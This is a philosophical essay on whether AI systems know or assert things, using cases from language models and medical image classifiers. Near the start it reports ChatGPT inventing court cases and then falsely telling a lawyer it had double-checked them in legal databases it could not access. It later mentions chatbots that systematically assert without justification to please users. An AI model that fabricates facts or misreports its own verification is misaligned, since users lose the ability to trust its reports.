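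Nagel compares Kornblith's gloomy picture with a 2023 court case. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer, asked ChatGPT for precedents and got several court decisions that didn't exist. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered that it had double-checked and the case was real and in the standard legal databases. The version he used had no access to those databases. Nagel explains that the answer was simply a likely continuation of a conversation that had already mentioned the case.

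But Nagel also describes a kind of reflection that worked. Researchers gave PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, arithmetic problems written for children of about 9 to 12. It got 12.5% right when simply asked, and 43% when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". In the longer answers, the model wrote out simple facts and then used them. Schwartz had instead asked whether an earlier answer was correct. The PaLM result supports Sosa's view that reflection can make a thinker more reliable, but the benefit came from working on the problem, not from examining the source of a belief.

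### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Some internalists hold that a person who knows something can always tell that she knows it. Goldman denies this, and the potsherd expert is a counterexample if Brandom describes her correctly. She doesn't believe that she knows the piece is Toltec, so she can't know that she knows it. An internalist can answer that she didn't know the piece was Toltec until she did her tests.

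In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues from a more ordinary case. Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches (about 55 feet) tall and can't judge its height to the nearest inch.

1. If the tree were one inch taller than a given height, Magoo couldn't know by looking that it wasn't that height. He has thought about his eyesight, so he knows this about himself.
2. He knows that the tree isn't 0 inches tall.
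3. Suppose that whenever he knows something, he also knows that he knows it. Then he knows that he knows the tree isn't 0 inches tall.
4. From the first step, he can work out that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he wouldn't know that it isn't 0 inches tall. But he does know that, so he concludes that the tree isn't 1 inch tall, and now he knows this too.
5. By repeating the reasoning 665 more times, he comes to know that the tree isn't 666 inches tall. But it is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false.

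Williamson rejects the supposition in the third step. He concludes that at some point Magoo knows that the tree isn't a certain height without being in a position to know that he knows it. Defenders of the principle can instead deny that Magoo knows the limits of his eyesight so exactly, or that he still has knowledge after hundreds of deductions, each of which may add a little risk of error.

Magoo has good reasons for thinking that the tree isn't tiny, so his case doesn't show that people can know things without reasons. But it does count against requiring a system to be able to certify all its knowledge as knowledge, because people with good eyes and good reasons would fail that test.

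### Five definitions applied to language models

Researchers often say that a language model "knows" a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared this practice with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and turned each definition into a condition that a model could meet. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with each definition.

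| Knowledge as | What the model must do, besides being right | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Be confident of the claim and everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Be confident, and have a justification that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
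| Something basic, with no further definition | Have the claim in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | Believe the claim only because of a concern for truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful belief | Probably be right about the claim and about relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The researchers tried some of the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by the first definition the model doesn't know that they are. When asked for a step-by-step explanation, it gave a correct one, so it does know by the second definition. It also knows by the last, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals.

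The first definition is too strict for people, who never believe everything that follows from their beliefs. The test for the second is too easy, because the correct explanation a model writes on request may have nothing to do with why it answered "yes". Fierro and colleagues cite Robert Nozick for justified true belief, but his best-known theory replaces justification with tracking the truth. The five definitions include neither that theory nor Goldman's, although these two are the most favourable to a system that is reliable but can't justify its answers.

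When asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. Both groups were more willing to say that such models could in principle know things.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) uses Sosa's distinction to take a position between the two answers. It argues that language models have something like animal knowledge, because they generalize reliably from their training data, but lack reflective knowledge, because they have no access to the reasons that justify what they have learned. They pass on the results of reasoning that people have already done. Hila compares this to an engineer using the Pythagorean theorem without knowing a proof. The theorem deserves her trust because other people have understood and checked the proof.

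The comparison also shows that much human knowledge consists of reliable beliefs that the believer cannot personally justify. Hila accepts this and concludes that justification belongs partly to the community, whose members each examine the reasons in their own field. On this view, the engineer differs from the model because she could study the proof and learn why the theorem is true.

Hila says that a language model can't justify its beliefs because it can't evaluate evidence and depends on data that people chose. That seems too strong as a general claim. If a model runs a program to test its answer and changes the answer when the test fails, it is responding to evidence that nobody put in its training data. Better tools for explaining networks wouldn't meet Hila's standard, since they would give the explanation to researchers rather than the model.

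### A model that never gives its real reasons

Brandom's limit doesn't exclude a model from knowledge just because its explanations never describe what led to its answers. The internalism he discusses doesn't require that reasons cause a belief. People form perceptual beliefs without reasoning and defend them afterwards. If Llama-3's explanation is a good argument that platypuses are mammals, it doesn't matter for this purpose that something else led to its answer "yes".

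A model's stated reasons count as its reasons for an answer only if the answer depends on them. They fail this test if the model would have written equally fluent reasons for the opposite answer and would have kept its answer after someone refuted them. The conflicting answers about eggs are some evidence of this failure, since the model didn't connect claims that bear on each other. In PaLM's arithmetic, the early steps the model wrote affected its final answer, which is evidence that they functioned as reasons. A model could pass this test in arithmetic and still fail it in law.

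A model might also cite its own track record, as the potsherd expert could if she trusted herself. If its developers tested it on capital cities and gave it the results, "I am usually right about capitals" could be a good reason. It would be a much weaker reason if the model had only checked its answers against more of its own answers. Vogel's example of Roxanne, the driver, illustrates this circularity.

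The limit does apply to a model with no working reasons for anything. Its users could still check its record and rely on it, as the archaeologist's colleagues rely on her, and some philosophers defend this kind of trust in computers as "computational reliabilism". But the archaeologist's unexplained impressions are an exception among countless beliefs she can defend, about microscopes, chemical tests and the history of the region, while this model would have only unexplained impressions. Brandom would call it a good measuring instrument and say that only its users have knowledge. Goldman's theory has no such limit, so a reliabilist who thinks a dog knows where its bowl is would ask only whether the model has beliefs and how often they are true on the given subject.

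## Who holds the justification when a classifier is accurate for reasons nobody can state?

Ophthalmologists can't tell from a photograph of a retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, whether the patient is a man or a woman. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a neural network that usually can (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017). They used data from 284,335 patients, mainly to predict risk factors for heart disease such as blood pressure and smoking, but they also had the network predict sex. The result surprised eye doctors, who knew of no difference that would explain it. Predicting sex this way has no obvious medical use because a patient's sex is normally on file, but those records make the predictions easy to check. This case of accuracy without reasons is well documented, unlike the philosophers'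 example of the chicken-sexer.

A medical classifier that is accurate for reasons nobody can state raises three questions with separate answers: what the network tracks, whether its classifications would be right for patients at other hospitals, and who, if anyone, is justified in relying on them.

### Pairs and percentages

Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.97 for predicting sex. Such a network gives each photograph a score, say from 0 for "certainly a woman" to 1 for "certainly a man". The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen man's photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5, and a network that scores every man's photograph above every woman's gets 1.

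The AUC here is the share of man-woman pairs in which the man's photograph gets the higher score, so an AUC of 0.97 doesn't mean that 97% of the verdicts are right. Suppose two men's photographs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two women's score 0.6 and 0.2. The man's score is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. If the program calls everyone above 0.5 a man, it gets two of the four people right. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises that to three, but the AUC stays at 0.75.

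Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) were clinicians who wrote no code. They gave 84,743 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to a Google service that designs and trains networks automatically. They reported that the resulting network had an AUC of 0.93 and labelled 86.5% of its test photographs correctly.

In a 2020 letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the original result. Several teams have now come close to it. In *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied Malay, Chinese and Indian adults in Singapore and got an AUC of 0.94 per person and 0.87 per photograph. In *The German National Cohort*, Roa, Beuse and colleagues (September 2026) reported that seven standard networks trained on photographs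 from about 45,000 people in Germany reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 and accuracies of 82% to 84%.

These studies are good evidence that retinas differ visibly between the sexes in many populations. They are weaker evidence that any one network can be trusted outside the setting where it was trained, because each team trained new networks on its own photographs and tested them on other people from the same study.

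### The same network in another hospital

External validation means testing a trained system on data from a source not used in its training. Korot and colleagues tested their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which used a different camera and treats many people with serious eye disease. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%.

Most of the fall in accuracy came from eyes with damage to the fovea, a small pit near the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The network correctly labelled 85.4% of the 144 Moorfields photographs without a foveal lesion, almost as high a share as in the Biobank, but 69.4% of the 108 with one. The overall figure of 78.6% therefore depends partly on how many of the Moorfields photographs showed lesions. In a clinic where four patients in five had foveal lesions, the same two rates would give an accuracy of about 73% (0.8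 × 69.4 + 0.2 × 85.4). These are rough estimates from a small sample, and because both sets of photographs were anonymous, the researchers couldn't rule out that some people were in both.

Reliability also varied among groups in Singapore. Betzler and colleagues found an AUC per photograph of 0.89 for people under 65 and 0.82 for older people. On photographs centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, the AUC was 0.91 for Malay and Chinese participants and 0.88 for Indian participants.

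### Fourteen guesses about the difference

To find out what a network responds to, researchers often start with a heat map, which colours the parts of a photograph that most affected the output. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* that the maps for the original Google network highlighted the optic disc in 78% of the samples and the blood vessels in 71%. But a map that highlights the disc doesn't show whether the network responded to the disc's size, its colour or the sharpness of its edge.

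In a 2023 study, Delavari and colleagues in Ipek Oruç's group at the University of British Columbia used heat maps only as a source of guesses. They trained a network to predict sex from just 3,306 retinal photographs and got AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. An identical network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. They then studied the heat maps and photographs that an algorithm had altered to push the network's output towards "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs stood out more.

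The group used these pictures to write down 14 hypotheses about measurable features. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up in another 400. In men's eyes, the vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more junctions, and they covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

These differences between averages are small. In the last set of photographs, men averaged about 351 vessel branches and women about 335, with a standard deviation of around 60 within each sex, so counting branches would hardly help anyone sort individual eyes by sex.

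The group also tested whether people could learn to see the differences. They asked 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs to pick out the man's eye in each of 100 pairs. The ophthalmologists got 51.6% right and the others 52.0%, which is no better than guessing. Everyone then spent about 15 minutes on training, with a presentation on the newly found differences and 50 practice pairs with the answers shown. Afterwards the ophthalmologists got 65.9% right and the others 66.2%, so years of examining retinas had given the experts no advantage.

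Because the task used pairs, these percentages can be compared directly with an AUC. The trained people did about as well as Oruç's small network on its weaker test set, and far worse than the Google network. Oruç told the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute that the shortfall indicates further differences nobody has found yet. It is also unclear how much the stated differences helped, since people may have picked up other cues from the practice pairs.

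Delavari and colleagues say the similar scores fit the idea that people had learned everything the network had. But two judges can be right equally often while relying on different cues. The experiment showed that men's and women's eyes differ in certain ways, but it didn't test whether the network uses those differences. Removing part of the picture gives more direct evidence of what a network uses. When Betzler and colleagues tested 649 photographs from the edge of the retina that didn't include the optic disc, the AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.85 for younger people and 0.76 for older people on edge photographs in general. So the disc seems to matter a lot, but the rest of the retina carries some information too.

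Even the differences between the sexes are not settled. Roa and colleagues found slightly denser vessels in younger women than in younger men, which seems at odds with the Vancouver result, though they used a different measure. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* describes earlier findings on vessel density as inconsistent. Measurements chosen by people have so far recovered only part of the signal. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of 0.78 in young adults from features such as vessel angles and disc shape.

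Oruç's group later trained networks on retinal images from people with diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*) matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease so that the networks couldn't use differences in these to predict sex. The better network had an AUC of 0.75. Its heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, but the researchers still couldn't say which features it was using.

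We therefore know only partly what the network tracks. It tracks sex through some features of the eye, and people can name a few candidates for those features. Even "sex" is a guess, because the training labels came from records. For one of the Biobank test photographs, the recorded sex differed from the genetic sex, and Korot and colleagues' network predicted the genetic one. A single case proves little, since the prediction had to match one or the other, but a large set of such cases would show whether the network tracks genetic sex or recorded sex.

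### An X-ray classifier that recognised hospitals

A network can also be accurate for a reason that should worry its users. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data.

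About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of those from the NIH. Any sign of where an X-ray came from was therefore evidence about pneumonia. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have had an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers trained a network to identify the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays, partly by using clues such as the metal markers that technicians place to show left and right.

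To see how much this mattered, they changed the mix of training examples. When pneumonia was equally common in the X-rays from both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its home data. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one hospital's X-rays as in the other's, its scores rose on the home data but not in Indiana. Part of the original network's success came from recognising the hospital, but it had evidently learned something about lungs too, since 0.815 is well above chance.

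The retinal network and the pneumonia network both did worse elsewhere, so finding the cause of a drop in external validation requires looking at the details. If the retinal network had relied on some quirk of the Biobank's cameras or clinics, it should have lost much of its accuracy on all the Moorfields photographs, but it lost about one percentage point on eyes without foveal lesions.

A system that relies on a shortcut can still be reliable. As long as the pneumonia network received X-rays only from the same two hospitals in the same proportions, its AUC would presumably have stayed near 0.93. A statistician who knew this could have relied on its rankings of those X-rays. The rankings would have been much less useful to a doctor comparing two patients in one ward, because both X-rays would carry the same hospital's marks.

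### Opening the network or testing it

On one view, nobody may rely on such systems until they can see how the output came about. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls this the transparency view and defines it by two conditions. Someone must show, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to the output, and the user must have reasons to believe that this was the path.

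His example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. The system can display its information as a graph of links between drugs, proteins and diseases. The graph shows that baricitinib inhibits a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells, and that some alternatives lack baricitinib's other useful effects. A doctor who follows these links has a reason to believe the recommendation.

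Nobody has provided anything comparable for the retinal network. The heat maps are a start, but they show only that something about the optic disc matters. Even the people who made Korot's network had little insight into its design, because the Google service chose the design for them. On a strict version of the transparency view, nobody is yet justified in believing the network's classification of an eye, however often it has been right.

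Durán defends an alternative he calls computational reliabilism, which adapts Goldman's process reliabilism to algorithms. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and an algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. By this he means a tendency to be right across suitable cases, not just a good record so far. People can find out whether an algorithm has this tendency without opening it, by looking for what he calls reliability indicators. They come in three types:

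- **Technical performance**, which includes error rates, sound handling of data, and validation against independent observations.
- **Scientific practice**, which covers how well the algorithm fits established theories and concepts, and the expertise of the people who built it.
- **Social assessment**, in which other researchers debate, test and try to replicate the results.

Durán compares this with trust in a microscope, which rests on the laws of optics, the user's skill and a community able to judge the user's reports. The retinal network does fairly well by the same standards. It has passed an external test for eyes without foveal damage, and other teams have obtained similar results. Its success also fits the earlier finding that women's retinas are thinner on average. So a user could be justified in believing its classification of an undamaged eye without knowing what the network responded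 to. Durán stresses that reliability may be local, and would presumably be more cautious about the damaged eyes at Moorfields.

### Accuracy and a classifier of faces

Computational reliabilism requires more than a good score. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals and reported an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that about 95% of the classifications were correct, which confuses AUC with accuracy, but his argument doesn't depend on that figure. He says that, whatever the score, nobody is justified in inferring from a person's face that they are a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection with any accepted body of knowledge about them.

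Wu and Zhang checked their result by retraining the network on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Oruç's group used the same kind of control. This control shows that the real labels are related to something in the pictures, but the relation could still be a shortcut. The pneumonia network would also have passed, because its labels were related to the hospital.

The retinal network is a difficult case for Durán. In 2017, no theory explained how a photograph of a retina could reveal a patient's sex. If an algorithm needs a well-understood link with established science, the retinal network's early users lacked justification, but if it doesn't, the face classifier's supporters can ask why their algorithm needs one. Durán says that indicators come in degrees and that no single one is decisive, but he leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict.

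Asking what would show that a verdict was wrong may be a better way to separate the two cases. A patient's sex can be checked independently of the photograph, and the check works equally well in a new hospital. Wu and Zhang's labels recorded which people were wanted by the police or had been convicted. A network that matched these labels perfectly might still have learned only whom the police suspect and the courts convict, or how the two groups of photographs were taken.

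Durán also objects that transparency justifies an output circularly, by citing the functions that produced it. These functions may show that the algorithm works consistently, but they can't show that its outputs are true. The objection is correct but limited. Someone could trace every step of the face classifier and still have no reason to believe its verdicts, but looking inside a system can give people a reason to distrust it. If a heat map highlights a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, a radiologist who knows that markers don't cause pneumonia can suspect a shortcut before anyone collects X-rays from a third hospital. Partial transparency could then serve as another reliability indicator, which Durán's definition seems to allow.

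### Who has to hold the reasons?

Under Durán's definition, a person can be justified in relying on an algorithm without knowing that it is reliable. Suppose a clinic buys the retinal network because the brochure looks good, and nobody there has heard of the Moorfields test. The network is still reliable for eyes without foveal damage, so by the definition the clinic's staff are justified in believing its verdicts on those eyes. They are in the same position as Roxanne, who trusts a fuel gauge she has never checked.

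In a 2026 reply to computational reliabilism, Schmidt and Blatt argued that responsible reliance requires justification held by particular agents and divided among institutions. For the retinal network, that justification might be divided among developers, an outside hospital, a regulator and a clinician. The developers know which photographs they used for training, and the hospital knows how the network performed on its patients. The regulator could check both the training data and the hospital's results, and approve the network only for eyes without foveal lesions. The clinician can see whether a patient has such a lesion. None of them needs to know how the network separates men from women or to hold all the evidence, but each holds a part that someone can ask for.

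This arrangement can fail even when the network works exactly as it did in testing. The developers may know about the 69.4% while the person at the clinic who needs that figure never hears of it. A pure reliabilist can count this as a failure only once the clinic uses the network on damaged eyes. On a view that requires particular people to hold the justification, the clinic is already at fault, even while it happens to be testing only healthy eyes.

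Durán could answer that his indicators already include expert knowledge and social assessment, so his account has a place for institutions too. The remaining disagreement is about the role institutions play. For Durán, good scientific practice helps make an algorithm reliable and show that it is, and that reliability justifies the user's belief. Schmidt and Blatt require users to have some justification of their own or a proper connection to someone who has it. Their position is closer to internalism about justification, but it doesn't require any one person to be able to reflect on all the reasons.

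Both sides and the defenders of transparency are describing what entitles people to believe an output. None of them requires the classifier to have any entitlement of its own. The retinal network produces a score for sex even when the photograph shows an eye with a damaged fovea. A clinician who has read the validation study can see the damage and give a reason for trusting that score less. She can also give a reason for trusting the score for an undamaged eye more, since the network was right about 85% of the time on such eyes at a hospital whose data was not used to train it. These reasons give her a warrant that doesn't depend on the network having one.

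## Does a model assert anything when it cannot give its own grounds?

The retinal network produces a score, and a clinician decides what to claim from it. A language model produces whole sentences, such as "Lyon is south of Paris", that already look like claims. To assert something is to put it forward as true and become answerable for it, and people can say a true sentence without asserting it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give the example of someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone.

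In 1942, G. E. Moore described a puzzle that shows what assertion adds. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true of someone, since it often rains without her noticing. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as believing that it is raining, and then denies believing it. The clash disappears if she isn't asserting the first half. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) imagine that a teacher asks a pupil, Robin, to read a line from a worksheet aloud and add a comment. Robin can then sensibly say, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."

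### What a speaker needs before asserting

Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know. Suppose a friend holds one of a million tickets in a lottery that has been drawn, but the result hasn't been announced. If you tell him flatly that his ticket lost, you are almost certainly right, but he can object that you don't know that. The objection would make no sense if a high probability were enough. People also challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?", which assumes that the speaker does know. Someone who flatly repeats a chatbot's answer, knowing only that it gets 95% of similar questions right, arguably makes the same mistake as you did about the ticket.

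Jennifer Lackey rejected Williamson's norm in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), using the case of Stella, a teacher whose faith leads her to believe that God created humans in their present form. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence strongly supports evolution, and she thinks teachers should teach what the evidence supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, and so presumably doesn't know it, but she seems to be doing what a good teacher should. Lackey proposes instead that a speaker should assert a claim only if it is reasonable for her to believe it and she asserts it at least partly for that reason. Stella meets both conditions. A defender of Williamson can answer that Stella is speaking for biologists, who do know that the claim is true.

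If Lackey is right, doubts about whether language models have beliefs aren't enough to show that they can't assert anything properly. But Stella can give the evidence that makes it reasonable to believe in evolution, and she teaches evolution because of that evidence. A model whose answer didn't depend on any evidence would fail Lackey's norm. Williamson's norm could be easier to meet, at least if reliabilism is true. On that view the potsherd expert knows that a piece is Toltec, so Williamson's norm allows her to say so even though she can't explain how she knows.

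Zheng and colleagues tested how 12 language models apply such norms to other speakers. Most of the models rated sentences like Moore's as less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. When the models reasoned before answering, their acceptance of such a sentence was 53 percentage points higher when the speaker, Robin, was reading it aloud than when she was asserting it. For an ordinary sentence, the difference was 6 points.

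Zheng and colleagues also described a case in which Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but doesn't believe that it is. If speakers may assert only what their evidence justifies, she can't say that the skywalk is unsafe. Nearly all the models answered that she might well say so, which suggests that they predict what speakers will say from what they believe. But when the models had to infer Robin's state of mind from her words, their answers often didn't fit this pattern. Some named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

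### Breaking a rule and not being subject to it

If a model can't give grounds for what it writes, it may be asserting things improperly, or it may not be asserting anything. We need some further reason to decide which. Someone who repeats a rumour as fact has still asserted it, which is why other people can criticise her for having no evidence. But the rules of chess bind only people who are playing, even if others know them. A player who moves a rook diagonally breaks a rule, while a toddler who pushes it diagonally doesn't, and a model that writes without grounds could be in either position with respect to the rules of assertion.

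According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), a chatbot that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar makes an assertion and presents itself as being in a position to know. It violates the norms of assertion because it has no justification for the claim, and it does so systematically because its training rewards pleasing answers.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that chatbots aren't subject to the norms at all. They set two requirements for being able to assert. A system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement. As Williams and Bayne explain, the second has three parts:

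- Others keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and posttraining arguably makes some models sensitive to human assessments. Still, Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests, so losing credibility can't be bad for them. They compare a chatbot to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. The thermometer responds to criticism, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it.

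On this account, being able to give grounds wouldn't help a model assert anything. A model with nothing to lose would fail the test even if it could perfectly justify every sentence, whereas a careless gossip passes because they have something to lose.

### Sellars on picturing and the space of reasons

Other philosophers connect assertion to reasons more closely. Many of them start from Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished two ways language relates to the world, one of which he called picturing. *In Defense of Picturing* (Sachs 2018) explains picturing with Sellars's example of a robot that wanders around, bouncing radiation off its surroundings and recording the results on a tape. The robot adds entries by inference and uses the tape to guide its movements. Because the surroundings affect what it records, the pattern of entries matches them better over time. Picturing is this match, a natural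 relation that scientists can study without asking what anyone means. Like the accuracy of a map, it comes in degrees.

The second relation is about justification. In 1956 Sellars wrote that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where speakers justify their claims or could justify them. McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, explains why Sellars thought only speakers could occupy this space. An animal that flees a predator is responding to something that is a reason to flee. But without language it can't step back and ask whether it should flee, so it doesn't respond to the reason as a reason.

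Sellars distinguishes picturing from reference. For him, words such as "refers" and "true" describe how expressions function in a language, while picturing is purely causal. This distinction allows a system to match the world closely and still have no place in the space of reasons. His robot is an example, since all its success comes from how well its tape maps its surroundings.

### Commitments, entitlements and a parrot

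Robert Brandom developed the idea of a space of reasons into an account of assertion. To assert something is to commit oneself to it, which allows others to use it as a premise and to ask for reasons. A speaker is entitled to her commitment if she can give those reasons. For example, a driver who says that the tank is half full is also committed to its not being empty. Her passenger may rely on her claim to plan a route or ask why she thinks so. If she has no answer, she loses her entitlement, but she remains committed until she takes the claim back. Each person in a conversation keeps track of what everyone is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

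Brandom doesn't require speakers to have a reason ready for everything they say. Many everyday claims are acceptable until someone raises a genuine doubt. A speaker can also answer a challenge by referring the challenger to her source. When a friend asks Luke, the logic student, why he thinks Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, he can point to the article he read. The article is wrong, but his friend can now examine it. So a person can assert something without working out her own grounds for it, if she can say where the claim came from.

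In Brandom's *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, a trained parrot says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It may be as reliable as a human observer. But the parrot doesn't treat "red" as ruling out "green" or as following from "scarlet", so it can't use what it says as a reason for anything or give reasons for it. People can draw conclusions from the noise, as they do from an instrument reading, but the parrot hasn't made a claim.

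The retinal network is like the parrot, because it responds reliably to photographs but can't connect its output to any other claim. A language model trained only on text can produce the sentences that link "scarlet" to "red" and "red" to "coloured", but it has never responded to anything red. Brandom follows Sellars in requiring both abilities. Many current models accept pictures as well as text, so they may have both abilities to some degree, and the main dispute about them is whether they commit themselves to anything.

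Brandom also discusses how a speaker avoids commitment, using Sellars's story of John, who works in a tie shop. John is good at naming colours until the shop installs electric lights, under which he often calls blue ties green. After discovering his mistake by taking ties outside, he says "It looks green" when he is tempted to call a tie green under the lights. According to Sellars, John is declining to endorse the claim that the tie is green, not reporting an inner appearance. Chatbots also write "it appears that", but these words withhold endorsement in the same way only if a model uses them where it is more likely to be wrong. Experiments on whether models can recognise their own false answers are relevant to whether they can do this.

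### Reference without assertion

Some philosophers therefore think a language model's words may refer even though the model asserts nothing. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, argues that models may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable statements, so settling the debate about reference would not solve the problem of factuality. Drawing on Brandom, he focuses instead on commitment and accountability. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) says that a model's outputs enter a practice in which people keep score but the model does not. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that models only conform to patterns of inference rather than follow rules. He calls their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which look like assertions although nobody undertakes the commitment.

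Sachs has also raised a problem about picturing, which anotherpanacea applies to language models in *Denotation Without Answerability*. A model trained on text inherits the results of other people's contact with the world, but without tools it has no independent way to check its sentences against the things that would confirm or refute them. It may write that a court case established a rule because legal writing is full of such sentences, and predicting the next token doesn't require that the case exist.

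The argument from scorekeeping is only partly convincing. Within a conversation, models often do something like scorekeeping. They avoid contradicting earlier answers, defend them against objections and sometimes withdraw them. Sambrotta would reply that this behaviour also consists of statistical regularities, but describing how a model was trained can't show that it makes no commitments, just as describing neurons can't show that people make none. Comparing conversations gives the argument better support. If someone told you yesterday that the deadline was Friday, you can hold her to it today, but the same model can tell two users opposite things without either answer counting against the other.

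If a model makes no assertions, Brandom's followers can't easily say that its own words refer. Brandom explains what words are about by their role in the claims people make, so on his view the model's sentences could refer only through the people who use them. The essay by anotherpanacea comes close to this when it says that a model's sentence can point to something if a user uses it that way. But someone who accepts Kripke's account of names and takes only the theory of assertion from Brandom can easily say both that the model asserts nothing and that its words refer. On Kripke's account, "Peano" in a model's output can refer to Peano because of the name's history, whether or not the model commits itself to anything about him.

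### The case that chatbots assert

One argument that chatbots can make assertions compares them to airport announcements. An employee who announces over a loudspeaker that a flight is boarding is making an assertion. Freiman and Miller asked in 2020 why the same announcement shouldn't count as an assertion when a computer makes it, since it has the same function and passengers learn the same thing from it in the same way.

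Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies that people don't learn from the two announcements in the same way. A speaker who tells someone something normally takes the hearer's goals into account and cares about getting things right for her. Almotahari calls this discursive respect. Anyone who benefits from another person's respect in a shared project owes respect in return, and failing to return it is a kind of free riding. But people don't owe language models this respect. He concludes that models don't have it for people, so they can't cooperate in conversation or assert anything.

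The argument seems to require too much. Passengers rely on a bored employee's announcement without wondering whether he cares about them, and the announcement is still an assertion. Almotahari says he is interested in the best cases of passing on knowledge, but then his conclusion is mainly that chatbots can't take part in assertion at its best.

Williams and Bayne think there is a serious case that chatbots make assertions. Some chatbots have the function of giving true information, which is partly why people use them. They also seem to do different things with words, such as asking, joking and warning. People worry when a chatbot makes up a fact but not when it makes up a story, which assumes that it sometimes presents things as fact. Chatbots also often explain, defend and retract what they have said.

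However, chatbots may lack beliefs, intentions, a full understanding of what they write and a grasp of what their readers think. Williams and Bayne suggest that these abilities come in degrees. When a toddler answers "Zoo!" to a parent who asks what she did today, it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, because she has only some of the relevant abilities, and only partly. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion. They think chatbots are proto-assertors too, though with different strengths and weaknesses from a toddler's.

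This describes chatbots' mixed abilities better than a simple yes or no. It is less clear how it applies to sanctions. Williams and Bayne count a chatbot that meets two of the three conditions as partway to being sanctionable, but the self-cleaning thermometer also meets two. A toddler is becoming someone others can hold responsible, and her parents already hold her responsible in small ways. A chatbot may become more accurate every year without coming any closer to having anything to lose from a sanction.

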